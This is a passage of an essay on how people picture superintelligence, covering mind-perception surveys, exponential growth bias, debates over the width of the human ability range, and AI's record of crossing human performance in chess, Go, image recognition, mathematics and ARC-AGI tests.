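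The second dimension is small, but it matters for characters such as God and the robot. On Gray and colleagues' chart, characters with no mind are at the bottom left, and adult humans are at the top right, high in both Experience and Agency. God is well off the path between them, with much Agency but little Experience. The robot is also well off the path. *Robots with Display Screens*, a study of how people react to robots' faces, reports that respondents gave this robot very little Experience and a moderate amount of Agency. A single line fairly summarizes how people compare a rock with a human, but it works worst for a superior mind and for a machine, and a superintelligent machine would be both.

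### Minds above the human one

People asked to compare minds readily rank some above their own. In *Subhuman, Inhuman, and Superhuman* (2008), Haslam, Suitner and colleagues examined how people in Australia, China and Italy think humans differ mentally from animals, robots and supernatural beings. In all three countries, people thought animals lacked humans' higher cognitive powers but had sharper senses. They saw supernatural beings as superior to humans in both respects. They thought robots chiefly lacked emotions and desires.

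In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 63% of Americans supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. Supporting a ban doesn't prove that someone expects such AI, but these respondents evidently understood the idea well enough to have a view on it. Like the angels ranked above humans on the great chain of being, this suggests that people can conceive of something cleverer than Einstein. If people resist the idea of superintelligence, the reason is more likely to be a belief about machines, or about what anyone could build, than a belief that no mind could exceed the human level.

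Belief in God is special in ways that limit the comparison. Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) shows that the survey introduced God as the being that many people consider "the ultimate source of knowledge, power, and love", then asked respondents to draw on their own beliefs. About 70% of the respondents were Christian. The more religious respondents were, the more Agency they gave God and the less they gave the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. People usually learn about God's superiority from a tradition as children, and few of them inferred it by extending a scale of intelligence past Einstein.

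Some of the apparent tendency to put humans at the top may come from the rating scale. Tzelios and colleagues used ratings from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), so a student who gave an adult human 7 for memory had no higher number left for Google or God. Gray and colleagues' respondents compared the characters directly, so they could say that God had much more of a capacity than a human did.

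Humans can also stay at the top of a ranking by scoring high on both Experience and Agency. Gray and colleagues found that liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction and thinking that it has a soul were each correlated with both dimensions. They suggest that this is why people had seemed to think of minds along a single dimension. On such a ranking, a machine that plans better than any human but feels nothing might still come below a small child. Someone who ranks minds this way could accept that machines will be vastly more capable than people and still call humans the highest beings.

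Some people may doubt that AI can match human abilities without having feelings. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view, to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers thought it would not. Someone who shares the public's view and thinks machines will never feel anything has a reason to expect AI to fall short of humans, and correcting where they place Einstein on a scale of intelligence would not remove that reason.

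What people count as distinctively human can also change. In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin reported experiments in which some participants read about advances in AI and others did not. Those who had read about AI rated traits that machines seem to lack, such as humour, morality and having relationships, as more essential to being human. People think humans share other traits with AI, such as using logic and remembering things.

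Santoro and Monin measured what people think makes us human, not how dangerous they think AI is. A person can decide that love is the essence of humanity and still fear a machine that has none. But the finding suggests that progress in AI might raise machines in people's rankings less than one would expect. If a computer does well at logic and people then give logic less weight, the computer may rank about where it did before.

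People's intuitions about superior minds may mislead them more about goals than about ability. In Gray and colleagues' survey, morality was grouped with memory and planning, so the characters people considered good at planning were mostly the ones they considered good at telling right from wrong. Linking the two is reasonable for animals and people but much less safe for a machine, because the argument for risk depends on a system that plans extremely well and has the wrong goals.

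In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found across nine studies with 3,895 participants that people infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence, including the motivation to do the right thing. In two early studies, with 331 and 374 participants, some people read experts' optimistic accounts of how intelligent AI would become, and others read pessimistic ones. Those who read the optimistic accounts expected AI to be more moral and more trustworthy. One version described the AI's success in vaccine research, which might itself make the AI seem moral, so the later studies described intelligence in more general terms.

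In two further studies, participants first rated an AI that was comparable to current ones, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. After its intelligence increased, they rated it as more moral. They also rated it as more dangerous, like the people who had read the optimistic accounts.

The rise in perceived danger does not fit the four-step explanation well. If people found it hard to see how much further a machine could go, or saw no harm in it, a description of a cleverer machine should not have worried them much. It did, even though no one had corrected their picture of the scale. But Myers and Everett did not ask participants where they would put Einstein, and a "breakthrough" may have sounded alarming for other reasons. Their experiments are the closest that AI research comes to the ideas in this section, but they test what people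 infer from intelligence rather than how people picture its range.

### Underestimating growth

A person could understand that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's and still expect machines to take centuries to get there. One reason might be exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it multiplies repeatedly.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16 after four years, having grown by 8 in the last of them. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 8 a year will predict 16 + (6 × 8) = 64 for the tenth year. The correct figure is 1,024, sixteen times as much. By the twentieth year, the straight-line prediction has reached 144 and the real quantity has passed a million.

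In classic experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. People's answers were far too low, and many were less than a tenth of the correct value. The faster the series grew, the worse they did. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

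In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread across the United States, Lammers and two colleagues studied whether the bias affected what people wanted to do about the virus. Their first study found that Americans tended to see the growth in cases as a straight line. In two more studies, they taught some participants how to avoid this mistake. Those participants then gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more.

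Wagenaar and Sagaria had found instruction useless, which seems to conflict with what Lammers and colleagues found. Different standards may partly explain this. Wagenaar and Sagaria wanted to know whether people could extrapolate correctly, while Lammers and colleagues needed only to move people's estimates in the right direction. Someone who raises a guess from 5% of the true value to 20% is still badly wrong, but may now be worried enough to stay at home.

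The coronavirus study is a good model for testing claims about superintelligence. Lammers and colleagues identified a misconception, corrected it in some people but not others, and then measured attitudes toward a policy. A similar study of the animal-to-human scale could show half of the participants a scale that extends far above Einstein, check that it changed how much further they thought machines could go, and then ask everyone how worried they were. The experimenters would need to leave out any mention of danger, or they could not tell whether the scale or the warning had affected how worried people were.

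People's misjudgments of growth are harder to correct for AI than for a virus. Epidemiologists can count cases, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence, and computing power is a poor substitute, so it isn't clear what would be doubling. To find out how fast AI's abilities have grown, researchers have to measure them task by task.

Exponential growth also stops. An epidemic slows when few people are left to infect, and the Econlib sceptic expects self-improving machines to slow down too. A person who predicts exponential growth with a straight line will be wrong while the growth lasts, but may be roughly right about where it ends.

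The bias could still affect how people see a machine that is approaching the human level. Suppose that a system's output on some task is a thousandth of a human expert's and doubles every year. After five years it has reached about 3%, and an observer could fairly report that five years of work have produced almost nothing. The system reaches 51% after nine years and passes the expert after ten, whereas an observer who extrapolated the first five years in a straight line would have expected it to take about 160. If the doubling continues for another ten years, the system will produce about a thousand times as much as the expert.

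## How wide the range of human ability is, and how fast machines cross it

How long a machine stays near the human level depends partly on how much people differ in ability. If the weakest person at a task produces half as much as the expert, a system whose output doubles every year needs only one year to get from the weakest person's level to the expert's. If the weakest person produces a hundredth as much, the system needs almost seven years, which is long enough for people to notice and respond.

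Yudkowsky and Bostrom think the human range, from the weakest human performance to the strongest, is narrow. Their critics think it is wide, and for some tasks they can cite decades of records.

### The diagrams

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all close together near the left-hand end. It corrects the everyday scale, which puts the village idiot and Einstein far apart. Yudkowsky's scale continues right toward imaginary minds such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He put Einstein next to the village idiot because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, and added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart.

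Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006. He told Yudkowsky it looked wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap between people who had grown up with the idea of planet-sized minds and people who hadn't. But Hofstadter had spent decades studying how minds work, and he may have had a different measure in mind.

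Carl Shulman had noticed academics who seemed to space these points evenly on a scale of intelligence: mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman, Einstein. This order oddly puts Einstein above transhumans, who are people enhanced by technology. The line in Yudkowsky's drawing of their view still continues past Einstein.

Bostrom used the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" when seen from a less parochial viewpoint, as quoted on organism.earth, a website that collects quotations. In the TED talk excerpted by CSER, he used the diagram to forecast AI's progress. AI would reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. "A few moments later" it would pass Ed Witten, a leading physicist.

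The blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a much larger audience. His *The AI Revolution* (2015) uses a pair of cartoons to contrast our "distorted view of intelligence" with reality. Futurist Gerd reposted them in *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015). Urban also describes a machine at the village idiot's level that works on improving its own intelligence, reaches Einstein's level, and then improves itself in bigger leaps (quoted in Kottke, 2015, *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*). Such an intelligence explosion would carry a machine across the human range quickly even if the range were wide, so it gives Urban a reason to expect a fast crossing that doesn't depend on the cartoons.

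Another of his drawings, a staircase, is about how much room there is above human intelligence. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes his description of a machine two steps above us, which we could no more understand than a chimpanzee can understand that humans build skyscrapers. The room above us could be vast whether or not Einstein is close to the village idiot in intelligence.

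### What the diagram measures

None of these drawings has any units. Put as an argument, the diagram comes to something like this:

1. All human brains share nearly the same design, and a chimpanzee's differs from it much more than any two human brains differ from each other.
2. Measured by design, then, the village idiot is very close to Einstein and much further from the chimpanzee.
3. The work of building a machine mind grows with the distance in design.
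4. So developers will take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and very little time to get from there to Einstein's.

One of the best objections is still Anna Salamon's, from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, which are preserved as Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* She pointed out that a scale of how much design effort a mind takes might look very different from a scale of what the mind can accomplish. The gap in design effort between chimpanzees and humans is obviously far larger than any gap between humans. She thought this was less obvious for accomplishments, especially inventions; neither the chimpanzee nor the village idiot, for example, has contributed anything to physics.

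Yudkowsky agreed that the scales were conceptually different but doubted they would diverge as much as his commenters believed. Hofstadter's remark makes good sense if he meant accomplishments.

### Distance in brain design

Neuroscientists can estimate how many neurons a brain has by breaking it down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Using this method, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found about 71 million neurons in a mouse's brain and 86 billion in a man's. She estimated that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion, based on how neuron numbers rise with brain size in other primates.

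A chimpanzee thus has almost 400 times as many neurons as a mouse, while a human has only three times as many as a chimpanzee. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is far larger as a ratio, but it adds 28 billion neurons, while the step from chimpanzee to human adds 58 billion.

Scott Alexander ran into the same problem in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He used the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans score three times as high as chimpanzees, but the difference in points is 2 for the first pair and 5 for the second. Alexander didn't know which comparison was right.

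Humans are much closer to each other than to chimpanzees in both neuron count and brain volume. Herculano-Houzel's team counted the neurons in four men's brains and found a standard deviation of about 8 billion, less than a tenth of the average. Brain volume varies more. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. He suggests that the spread among the men is about as large as the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee, though by his figures the spread is 450 cubic centimetres and the gap is at least 550.

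Neuron counts, brain size and shared brain parts don't measure intelligence very well. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as we do, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cites Richard Dawkins for the claim that the novelist Anatole France, who won a Nobel Prize, had a brain of less than 1,000 cubic centimetres, which would be smaller than any in Alexander's sample. Another commenter noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so comparing brain parts would put Einstein close to a mouse.

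Still, human brains are clearly very similar. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, and any two living people are far more closely related than a human and a chimpanzee. The weak premise is the third, that a small difference in design takes an engineer little work.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, argues against this premise with an analogy in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some do hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely crawl because a part is broken, such as a fuel tank, which can be fixed in an afternoon. If you are building a car of your own, getting it to crawl does not mean it will soon race. Turning it into a rocket car could take two centuries, because nobody has done the design work yet.

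A clever person may likewise be a better-made copy of the same design. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people always carry more of them than others. This would produce a range of intelligence whether improving on the human brain was easy or nearly impossible. Grace also observes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody thought AI was about to surpass living people because it had surpassed dead ones long ago.

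I find this a convincing objection to the argument that machines will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It doesn't show that the crossing will be slow, though, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the variation among people reveals little about the pace of AI either way. The analogy is also less reassuring once engineers have their own rocket car. A company with a working language model can often get a better one by training a larger version of much the same design for longer, which is more like mending a fuel tank than inventing a rocket.

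### Distance in what a mind can do

Critics of the diagram have a stronger case when they measure results, and AI Impacts has collected several examples. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. These are differences among people good enough to become researchers or enter a mathematics contest, so the gap between the best of them and an ordinary person must be even larger.

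Chess ability has a well-defined unit, the Elo point. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the weaker player in games between them. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner rates about 800 and an average player 1,500, while Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014. The average player is therefore about 700 points above a beginner and almost 1,400 below the best.

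For most tasks the human range also starts at zero, because some people cannot do the task at all. AI Impacts' impression is that other people are spread over the whole range between them and the champion. If the village idiot and the chimpanzee both score zero at chess, Einstein is equally far ahead of both.

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of evidence because anyone can make a gap look enormous by picking a suitable scale, such as the number of times a person has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments, because two identical Einsteins would have very different careers if one spent his life in an asylum. He also imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to lower the whole IQ distribution by one standard deviation, or 15 points. He thought the next generation would still have physicists. Some would be people who manage a McDonald's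 in our world, but their teachers would have called them bright from an early age and sent them to university.

The thought experiment shows that jobs and schooling exaggerate the differences between people, but not by how much. The physicists in the depleted world might still be much worse at physics. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the variation in its examples comes from general ability rather than practice or separate skills.

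Psychologists find a narrower human range when they measure simple abilities instead of careers. David Wechsler, who devised the most widely used IQ tests, collected measurements of simple abilities in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He compared people near the two extremes of a group of a thousand and usually found that the best were only two or three times as good as the worst.

Shockley's explanation of his results shows how both findings can be true. He supposed that publishing a paper takes eight separate abilities, among them choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each of them will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

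A machine that improved by 50% at each of Shockley's eight abilities would likewise multiply its output by 26. The range of human results can therefore be very wide and still take machines little time to cross. The forecast that machines will move quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's could still be right, even though the critics' examples refute the claim that the two men can do nearly the same things.

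How wide the range looks depends on which abilities one counts. One of Yudkowsky's commenters gave three examples. If theoretical physics counts most, Einstein is far ahead, and an average person is down with the chimpanzee and the mouse. If language counts most, Einstein and the average person are close together and well ahead of the chimpanzee. If recognising objects and finding one's way around count most, all four are close together. Some critics conclude that there is no single scale of intelligence.

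Alexander considered whether the even spacing might be roughly right. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If developers took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and continued at the same rate, they would need another 45 to reach Einstein's, and their machines would spend over 37 of those years within the human range. A year earlier, in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander had given similar numbers as an example of the mistake.

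He was not sure he believed the new theory. To make it seem less absurd, he pointed out that the absolute difference in size between two subspecies of blue whale is greater than that between a bacterium and an elephant. Humans might be as extreme in brainpower as whales are in size. This did not fully reassure him, because evolution would then have made humans enormously cleverer than apes in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works.

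### How long machines have taken

If the human range is narrow in engineering terms, machines should take much longer to reach the bottom of it than to cross it. AI Impacts tested this prediction on tasks where machines had already overtaken people. It measured the crossing from when a program first performed as well as a human beginner to when one outperformed the best human.

| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to best human | Dates of crossing |
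|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | 4 to 5 | about 38 | about 1956 to 1994 |
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | 1957 to 2006 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | before 1987 to 2017 |
| Image recognition | over 14 | 3 | 2012 to 2015 |

The prediction is badly wrong for board games. The first complete chess program played about as well as a beginner, and programs took another half century to pass the world's best player. AI Impacts puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka's rating of 2,902 exceeded any human's. Many people would put it in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but even that makes the crossing 40 years long. Progress was also slow in StarCraft, a fast-moving video game. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

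The dates are rough. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and notes that its accounts conflict. The program Chinook never beat the champion Marion Tinsley, and the crossing ends with a match in which they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses only informed guesses for the early programs, which didn't enter tournaments. But the crossings took decades, so errors of a few years hardly matter.

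The choice of starting point matters more. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* had used Go as an example of sudden progress. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on equal terms, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Grace's thirty years and Alexander's six months describe the same history, in which programs improved slowly from beginner to strong amateur and then quickly from there to the top.

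The programs' methods explain much of this. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the old chess programs examined chains of moves and replies. Each additional move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions, so exponential growth in computer speed extended the lookahead only at a steady rate. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering and didn't spend time on the rest. The human range in Go was as wide in 2015 as in 1990, but programs crossed their part of it at very different speeds.

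Chess may also be a poor test because animals don't play it, so its scale starts at roughly the human beginner and leaves out the long stretch of animal intelligence that the diagram puts below the village idiot. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful computer that has been locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*. A user who needs a calculator has to build one out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it will be very slow however good the computer is. A bad chess player may likewise have a brain that is superb at climbing trees and recognising faces but can use very little of its power for chess.

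If this theory is right, machines should cross the human range quickly on tasks that brains evolved to do. Image recognition fits this pattern. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and a person or program gets five guesses at the category of each one. Programs took at least 14 years to match an untrained person, then three more to surpass a trained one.

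But these human scores are flimsy. The untrained level is the median of five people, the researchers and a few friends, who got between 74% and 89% right. The trained level comes from the better of two people who had studied the categories, who got 94.9% right. Nobody competes at this task for a living, and if millions of children practised it as they practise chess, the best people might be far better and machines might have needed longer to catch them.

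Driving also draws on abilities that brains evolved, and machines improved at it slowly. In 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the driverless-car company Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

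A machine like this is far above humans at some parts of the task and below them at others. Alexander suggested that many machines that seem to be at the human level are really like this. He was puzzled that their strengths and weaknesses so often average out to somewhere within the human range. This may be partly because one weak ability can limit a machine's overall performance. A car with perfect reflexes that can't cope with roadworks isn't yet a good driver, and it may stay within the human range for years while engineers work on that problem. The delay would then reflect the car's uneven abilities rather than a wide gap between good and bad human drivers.

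### The recent record

Language models are a better test of the diagram than chess programs, because they do many different things. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that machines had spent about five years crossing it, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that they had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024.

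Five years is much longer than Bostrom's "few moments", but much shorter than the seventy years that came before. The 2008 diagram doesn't show which comparison to make. The last few years count against it as a forecast that machines would cross the human range in days or weeks, but they can be taken as support for it as a claim about proportions.

Machines crossed the range of human ability faster in mathematics than in chess. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a contest for American high school students, which put it near the bottom of the field. By the summer of 2025 AI systems were performing at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and in 2026 they solved famous open problems.

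The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, are puzzles that are fairly easy for people and hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

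The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses small interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

These percentages are a poor guide to how far AI has moved in a matter of months along the line from the village idiot to Einstein. Suppose that every puzzle in a test requires holding seven things in mind at once. A machine that can hold six will score 0%. One that can hold seven is only slightly better but will score 100%, the same as a machine that can hold seven thousand.

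The score also depends on the setup, not only on the model. A change of setup raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points, to a perfect score. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of Astra there.

Chollet's team chose its puzzles because machines were bad at them, so machines started unusually far behind people. A famous test also attracts people determined to do well on it. If the team had tested arithmetic, it would have found machines above the human range from the start. Success at one kind of puzzle may not carry over to others, or even to ordinary uses of the same skill. AIhub, describing research by David Mayo of MIT, notes that people outperform object-recognition programs in real use even though the programs do well on the standard sets of images. Researchers had missed this partly because they had no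 measure of how hard each image was.

To tell whether a machine has crossed the human range, one needs not only its score but also the scores of weak, average and excellent people, which are surprisingly hard to find. The project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to time how long machines took to get from the worst human performance to the average, and from there to superhuman skill. That plan changed mostly for practical reasons, one of which was that developers test some programs only against experts.

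Both sides can explain away the other's best cases. Someone who thinks the human range is narrow can say that chess took 49 years because early programs used a bad method on slow computers, and that machines that learn have crossed the range much faster. A critic can answer that the crossings on ImageNet and ARC-AGI were quick because the human range on those tests is poorly measured or because it is easy to build systems specifically for them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither accounts for all of the other side's evidence. The slow crossings show that nothing about human brains guarantees a quick one. Since other crossings were fast, decades of warning in one task don't guarantee the same in the next.

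Years are also a misleading measure of how much work went into this progress. Companies have been multiplying the computing power they use to train their leading models several times over each year, so the five years Yudkowsky counts probably involved far more computation than the previous seventy. The critics could therefore be right that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is very large when measured by computation. But machines would still have covered it in five years, which matters to governments because they have to plan in years.

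## How far and how fast ability could rise past the human level

Headroom is how much better than the best human it is possible to be at a task. Without any, machines could match the best humans but never surpass them. Superintelligence would then be impossible, and people who put the best humans at the end of the scale would be right.

### What limits a brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of the energy a resting body burns, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. A bigger brain would need more food, and a baby with a bigger head would have more trouble getting through the birth canal.

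In a larger brain, signals would also have further to travel along the thin fibres called axons. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but doubling its width doubles the energy it uses and speeds up the signals by only about 40%. Thinner axons would save space and energy, but the tiny channels that produce each pulse sometimes open at random, and a thinner axon has fewer of them to average out the errors. Below a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, an axon would keep firing at random. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who calculated this limit with colleagues, says that axons in the cortex are already close to it.

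Brains made of neurons may therefore have little room to improve. Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

Computers escape most of these constraints. A data centre isn't limited to the size of a skull, and it can draw 100 megawatts of power, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a processor takes billions of steps in that time. Chips also face a trade-off between size, noise and energy, because a single misplaced atom matters in a small enough transistor. But engineers can add more chips or start again with a new design, while evolution can only modify existing parts.

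Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that humans may be about the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation. People went from the first farms to computers in roughly 12,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have changed their brains much. If civilisation begins soon after a species becomes clever enough for it, the first species to start one will be only just clever enough, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the highest level of intelligence possible.

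The argument has a gap. Our species lived for perhaps 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so something other than intelligence, such as the climate or the slow build-up of knowledge, may have determined when farming began. The argument also doesn't show how far ability could rise above the human level.

James Miles argued in Philosophy Now that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. His reason is that once language let people live in huge groups held together by culture, natural selection no longer favoured cleverer people. Even if he is right, this is a limit on what evolution will produce, whereas AI companies select their systems for ability and will continue to do so. On his account, human intelligence stopped rising because the selection pressure disappeared, not because minds had reached their limit, so the account is consistent with ability rising far above the human level.

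### Three ways to surpass a human mind

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

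Suppose a machine thinks exactly like a good doctoral student, but 10,000 times as fast. A thesis that takes the student five years takes the machine a little over four hours. In a year the machine does 10,000 years of the student's thinking, though every thought it has is one the student could have had.

The advantage shrinks when the machine has to wait for a physical process. If the student spends one of the five years growing plants, the machine also needs that year, plus about three and a half hours for the other four years of work. It then finishes five times as fast as the student instead of 10,000 times as fast.

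Collective superintelligence depends on how cheaply a company can run copies of an AI system. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, point out that these copies can keep sharing what they learn. They also estimate how fast the supply of computing is growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better methods get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Together, these multiply the supply by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If the trend lasted for ten years, the world could run ten billion copies for every AI system it can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

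Spending can't keep growing like that indefinitely. But Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI job to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending stops growing, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems.

A larger group doesn't always think better. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and won. A large group does best when it can divide the work into parts and recognise a good answer that one member finds.

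### Universal learners and tasks with a limit

People who doubt that ability could rise far past the human level mostly doubt the third form. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He reasons by analogy with computers. Once a computer can run any program, no other computer can calculate anything that it can't, though others may be faster or have more memory. If people are universal learners in this sense, and can extend their memory with paper and their speed with machines, then a superintelligence could never have an idea that we couldn't eventually understand.

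Even if a person could do anything a machine can, given enough time, that would be much less comforting than it sounds, because the time needed could be enormous. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion sums to produce one word. A person could do the same sums by hand, but at one a second they would take more than 6,000 years.

It isn't obvious that people are universal learners. Many would never master quantum mechanics, however good their textbooks and however long they lived. If universality is all or nothing, it must appear suddenly at some level of ability, and nobody has said which. If it comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than Einstein had.

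N. Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that humans may have an advantage because they take in and give out information very slowly, so they have to compress what they know into general ideas. A machine that can read several books in seconds has less need to do this and might never form ideas as deep. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human ideas at least to some degree, though they aren't sure this is enough.

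Some tasks have a ceiling that people have already reached. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a superintelligence would also draw against a careful child. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in draughts also ends in a draw. The best human players had come close to perfection, so machines had little room to improve on them.

In other tasks the limit comes from the world. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement offsets about ten doublings. Missing information also limits ability, since no amount of intelligence will recover the words of a letter that burned before anyone read it.

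Slow experiments are a less rigid limit. To find out whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at seventy, researchers must wait thirty years, unless someone finds a blood test that predicts the result sooner. A cleverer researcher is more likely to find such a test, and can also choose better experiments and run more of them at once.

Headroom above the human level varies by activity from none to very large, which a single line with Einstein near the end can't show. The argument for risk only requires enough headroom in activities that bring power, such as research, persuasion, planning and breaking into computers. Limits on playing noughts and crosses or forecasting next month's weather don't affect that argument.

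### Go and the mathematics of 2026

In Go, there turned out to be a lot of room to improve on human play. People had played the game for more than 2,500 years, and millions had studied it. In 2017 DeepMind published the results of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

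DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 after forty days of training, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. A gap that large on the Elo scale means the weaker player should score about one point in every 4,000 games. The ratings come from matches between programs, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but the best human Go players were clearly far below the best possible level of play.

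Go is unusually easy for a machine to learn because a program can readily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. A program can also be far better than humans on average and still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a strong program that had learned in a similar way. He used a trick that researchers had found with the help of another program.

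AI's results in mathematics this year are better evidence, because a famous open problem is one that the best humans have failed to solve. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carried a million-dollar prize. The solution shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Live Science* reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Together they ran for about 880,000 hours, as many as a full-time worker does in 440 years. This is close to what Bostrom meant by collective superintelligence, though only in one field.

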